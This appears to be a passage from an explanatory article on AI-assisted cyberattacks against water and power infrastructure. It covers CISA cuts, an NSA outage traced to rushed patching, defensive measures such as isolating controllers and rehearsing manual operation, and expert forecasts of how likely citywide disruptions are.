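Other kinds of help may shrink. The Trump administration's proposed 2027 budget would cut $386 million and 867 positions from CISA, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. The cuts would fall partly on staff who look for weaknesses and support companies in the field. Jones (2026) reports in *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat* that state officials say they too lack the money, staff and training to protect water and energy. In March, Congress was renewing the main cyber-security grants for state and local governments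 without adding new money.

New York is the first state to set detailed minimum security rules for water systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Cyber Grants for States Are Authorized but Unfunded, Officials Say* (2026). The state also offers utilities grants and advice from full-time state employees. A small utility probably needs that kind of help before it can make much use of an AI tool's list of flaws.

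### When the fix causes the outage

On 17 November 2026 the internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said systems had not come back as expected after staff patched flaws in the programming language PHP. AI had helped find two critical flaws in the language, and on 21 October the FBI, NSA and CISA had told organisations to install the fixes immediately or take affected systems offline, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The NSA staggered some employees' arrival times but said its most important work was unaffected.

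Many people suspected an attack because Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple had outages in the same week as a nationwide grounding of flights. Clayton said the government had looked for signs of an attack and found none. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, also saw no indication of an attack or a coordinated effort, according to WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*.

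The outages could be separate and still have similar causes. Warner said AI was finding flaws in so many systems that companies and agencies had to patch them "often all at once". The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that two unnamed people told the news site Nextgov that most of the outages appeared to come from rapid patching. The flight grounding was an exception, because it began when a router was installed.

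A utility faces the same choice between the risk of patching and the risk of waiting. If a water company installs 50 urgent updates a year, and each has a 1% chance of taking down a control system, there is a 39% chance of at least one such failure during the year. The company can lower the risk by testing each update on a spare controller, and limit the harm by filling its tanks beforehand and having a crew ready. An attacker would not give it time to prepare, so a failed update should usually cause a shorter outage than an attack on the same equipment.

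A faulty update would do more damage if hundreds of utilities installed it in the same week, much as CrowdStrike's customers all installed one in 2024. Normally some companies update later and can learn from the problems of those that went first. They mostly lose that protection when the government tells everyone to patch immediately.

### Measures that work against any attacker

Marcus Hutchins is a British security researcher who in 2017 stopped WannaCry, a self-spreading program that infected computers in more than 150 countries. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), he argues that fast, automated attacks are decades old and that the defences against them don't require AI. This is particularly true of machinery, because a model cannot log in to a pump controller that it has no way to contact, however good it is at guessing passwords.

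The table shows which link in the chain from an AI system to a city without water each measure breaks.

| Measure | Link it breaks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Taking controllers off the internet | Reaching the machinery | An intruder may still come through the office or a contractor |
| Separating networks | Reaching the machinery, and spreading from site to site | Staff may leave a connection open for convenience |
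| Independent safety systems | Causing physical damage | They may protect a pump by stopping it |
| Practised manual operation | Stopping the service, and keeping it off | There may be too few trained staff |
| Spare parts | Keeping the service off | A replacement is vulnerable too if the intruder is still inside |
| Household supplies | None, but they reduce the harm | Supplies run out |

CISA's CI Fortify programme focuses on isolation and recovery. It asks operators to assume that phones, internet and suppliers are unreliable and that intruders already have some access to the control network, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. Operators should be able to disconnect the control network from everything else and keep essential services running for weeks or months, reports Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure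 Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. CISA also wants them to keep backups and regularly practise restoring systems or switching to manual operation, according to SecurityWeek.

Running pumping stations by hand for weeks is demanding. Keeping one person at a station around the clock takes 21 eight-hour shifts a week, or more than four full-time employees. A company with ten stations would need over forty, unless some stations need only occasional visits. Most utilities could manage a day more easily than a month, and a day is often enough to get an intruder out of a small system or replace a controller.

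Defenders can offset a large gain in attackers' hacking skill by practicing their response. In the invented five-step attack, AI raised the chance of success from 0.0003 to 0.00144. If well-rehearsed crews reduced the attacker's chance of keeping the water off for a day from 0.1 to 0.02, the chance of the whole attack succeeding would fall to 0.000288, slightly lower than it was without AI.

Households can also prepare. In March 2025 the European Union advised residents to keep enough food, water and other essentials for 72 hours (Fortune's *The European Union just issued a dire warning* (2025)). That would have been more than enough for the Iberian blackout a month later. Stored supplies also help against false information, because people who already have water at home have less reason to rush to the shops when they hear a rumour.

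### More frequent attacks, or the loss of a city

Specialists who seem to disagree about the danger are often predicting different things. In August 2026 more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, signed an open letter saying that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk, but the signatories don't estimate the chance that a whole city will lose a service.

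Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) notes that they made no specific commitments. But there is independent evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent. Clients of the insurance company Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026). Two fortnights are weak evidence of a trend, but Charl van der Walt of Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 extortion attacks in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025. Much of that growth came before AI was very useful to hackers, and he thinks AI is exposing existing security problems more than creating them.

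Robert Lee believes defenders could win, though he doesn't expect them to. He thinks the situation is less bad than people like to imagine but worse than most realise. He regards talk of an AI catastrophe as a distraction from attacks that people are already carrying out with AI's help, but he expects attacks on industrial equipment to kill people. According to Adevărul, he says criminals can now get capabilities that only armed forces and intelligence services used to have. He also worries that Russian hackers could use AI to analyse what they learned from attacking Ukraine's grid and plan larger attacks.

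Lee has a commercial interest in such worries, but he did not endorse the more dramatic scenarios. His prediction of deaths is mainly about how severe attacks will be, and an attack on a single hospital or chemical plant could fulfill it without a citywide outage.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI research company Elicit, was more concerned about losing whole services. In October 2026 he said it was plausible that within a year AI-powered attacks would target the power grid, banking, the internet or water supplies. He recommended preparing for two weeks of disruption with at least 14 gallons (53 litres) of water per person, enough cash for several weeks, and backup power costing about $1,250 to $5,000. Two weeks is close to the average outage in the most extreme version of Lloyd's blackout scenario, so his advice makes most sense as preparation for regional disruption.

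Tom's Guide objects that Stuhlmüller presented no evidence for his timescale, and that attackers would face large technical barriers. But calling a disruption plausible is a weak claim. The British government plans for a severe attack on a water company even though it considers one "highly unlikely". Stored water and a few days of food are cheap and also useful in storms and floods. The case for a $5,000 power system depends much more on whether Stuhlmüller's forecast is right.

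Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, also thinks a major attack could black out a large city, or even several in the American Midwest. But in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* he expects it to hit a few specific targets or one industry, because using up the best tools on everything would make no sense for attackers. Axios later interviewed more than 50 people in government, business, AI and security. According to Inc. Russia's summary, they expected frequent disruption over the next year and a half, such as a day without banking. They thought it would probably take a national government to cause a regional blackout, and that America's thousands of separate power companies might keep an attack's effects within one region.

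Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says his reasonable worst case is an attack that gets out of control by accident, like a more powerful WannaCry or NotPetya. NotPetya, a destructive Russian program, caused about $10 billion of damage in 2017. In the attack Martin describes, ambulances would turn back and shops could not take payments. It could disrupt many cities at once while leaving most machinery unaffected and power and water running.

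Claims about the largest disruptions have the weakest support. In CSIS's scenario for 2030, the United States loses power, banking, flights and phone lines at the same time. The CSIS article calls this "unnervingly plausible" and cites Mythos Preview's results on AISI's hacking puzzles. But those puzzles don't test whether attackers could get into many different kinds of equipment and keep them all out of action, which a nationwide outage would require.

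An article in Lawfare argues that AI lets hackers do more, faster, but that there is little evidence it makes states more reliable at getting in, avoiding detection and producing the result they want. If that is right, AI should lead to many more local attacks before it makes a regional blackout much more likely, since a blackout requires reliability at many sites. But the argument relies on attacks that have become public, and Hutchins, like Ginter and colleagues, thinks the leading states are saving their better tools for later.

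### The survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a forecast that looks more precise. Like Murray and colleagues, the researchers used the Delphi method. They surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

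On average, the experts gave "weapons and cyberattacks" a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies continued as they were. If the chance were the same every year, that would be about 4.6% a year. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the five-year estimate fell to 12%. More than a quarter of the experts chose this category as one of their three greatest concerns, more than chose any other.

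None of these figures is the probability of a city losing its power or water. The category covers biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons as well as cyberattacks, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask about cyberattacks separately. The survey defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. GovAI's week-long American blackout would just reach that financial threshold. At the same cost per person-hour, a day without power in a city of a million people would cost about $144 million, which is near the bottom of the survey's "severe" level, below catastrophic.

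The 21% may also overestimate what it does measure. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are not trained forecasters and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI. In earlier studies, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts did. But the experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed might give higher estimates now, because they answered before any model had completed AISI's simulated attack on an office network and before the July 2026 attacks on water systems.
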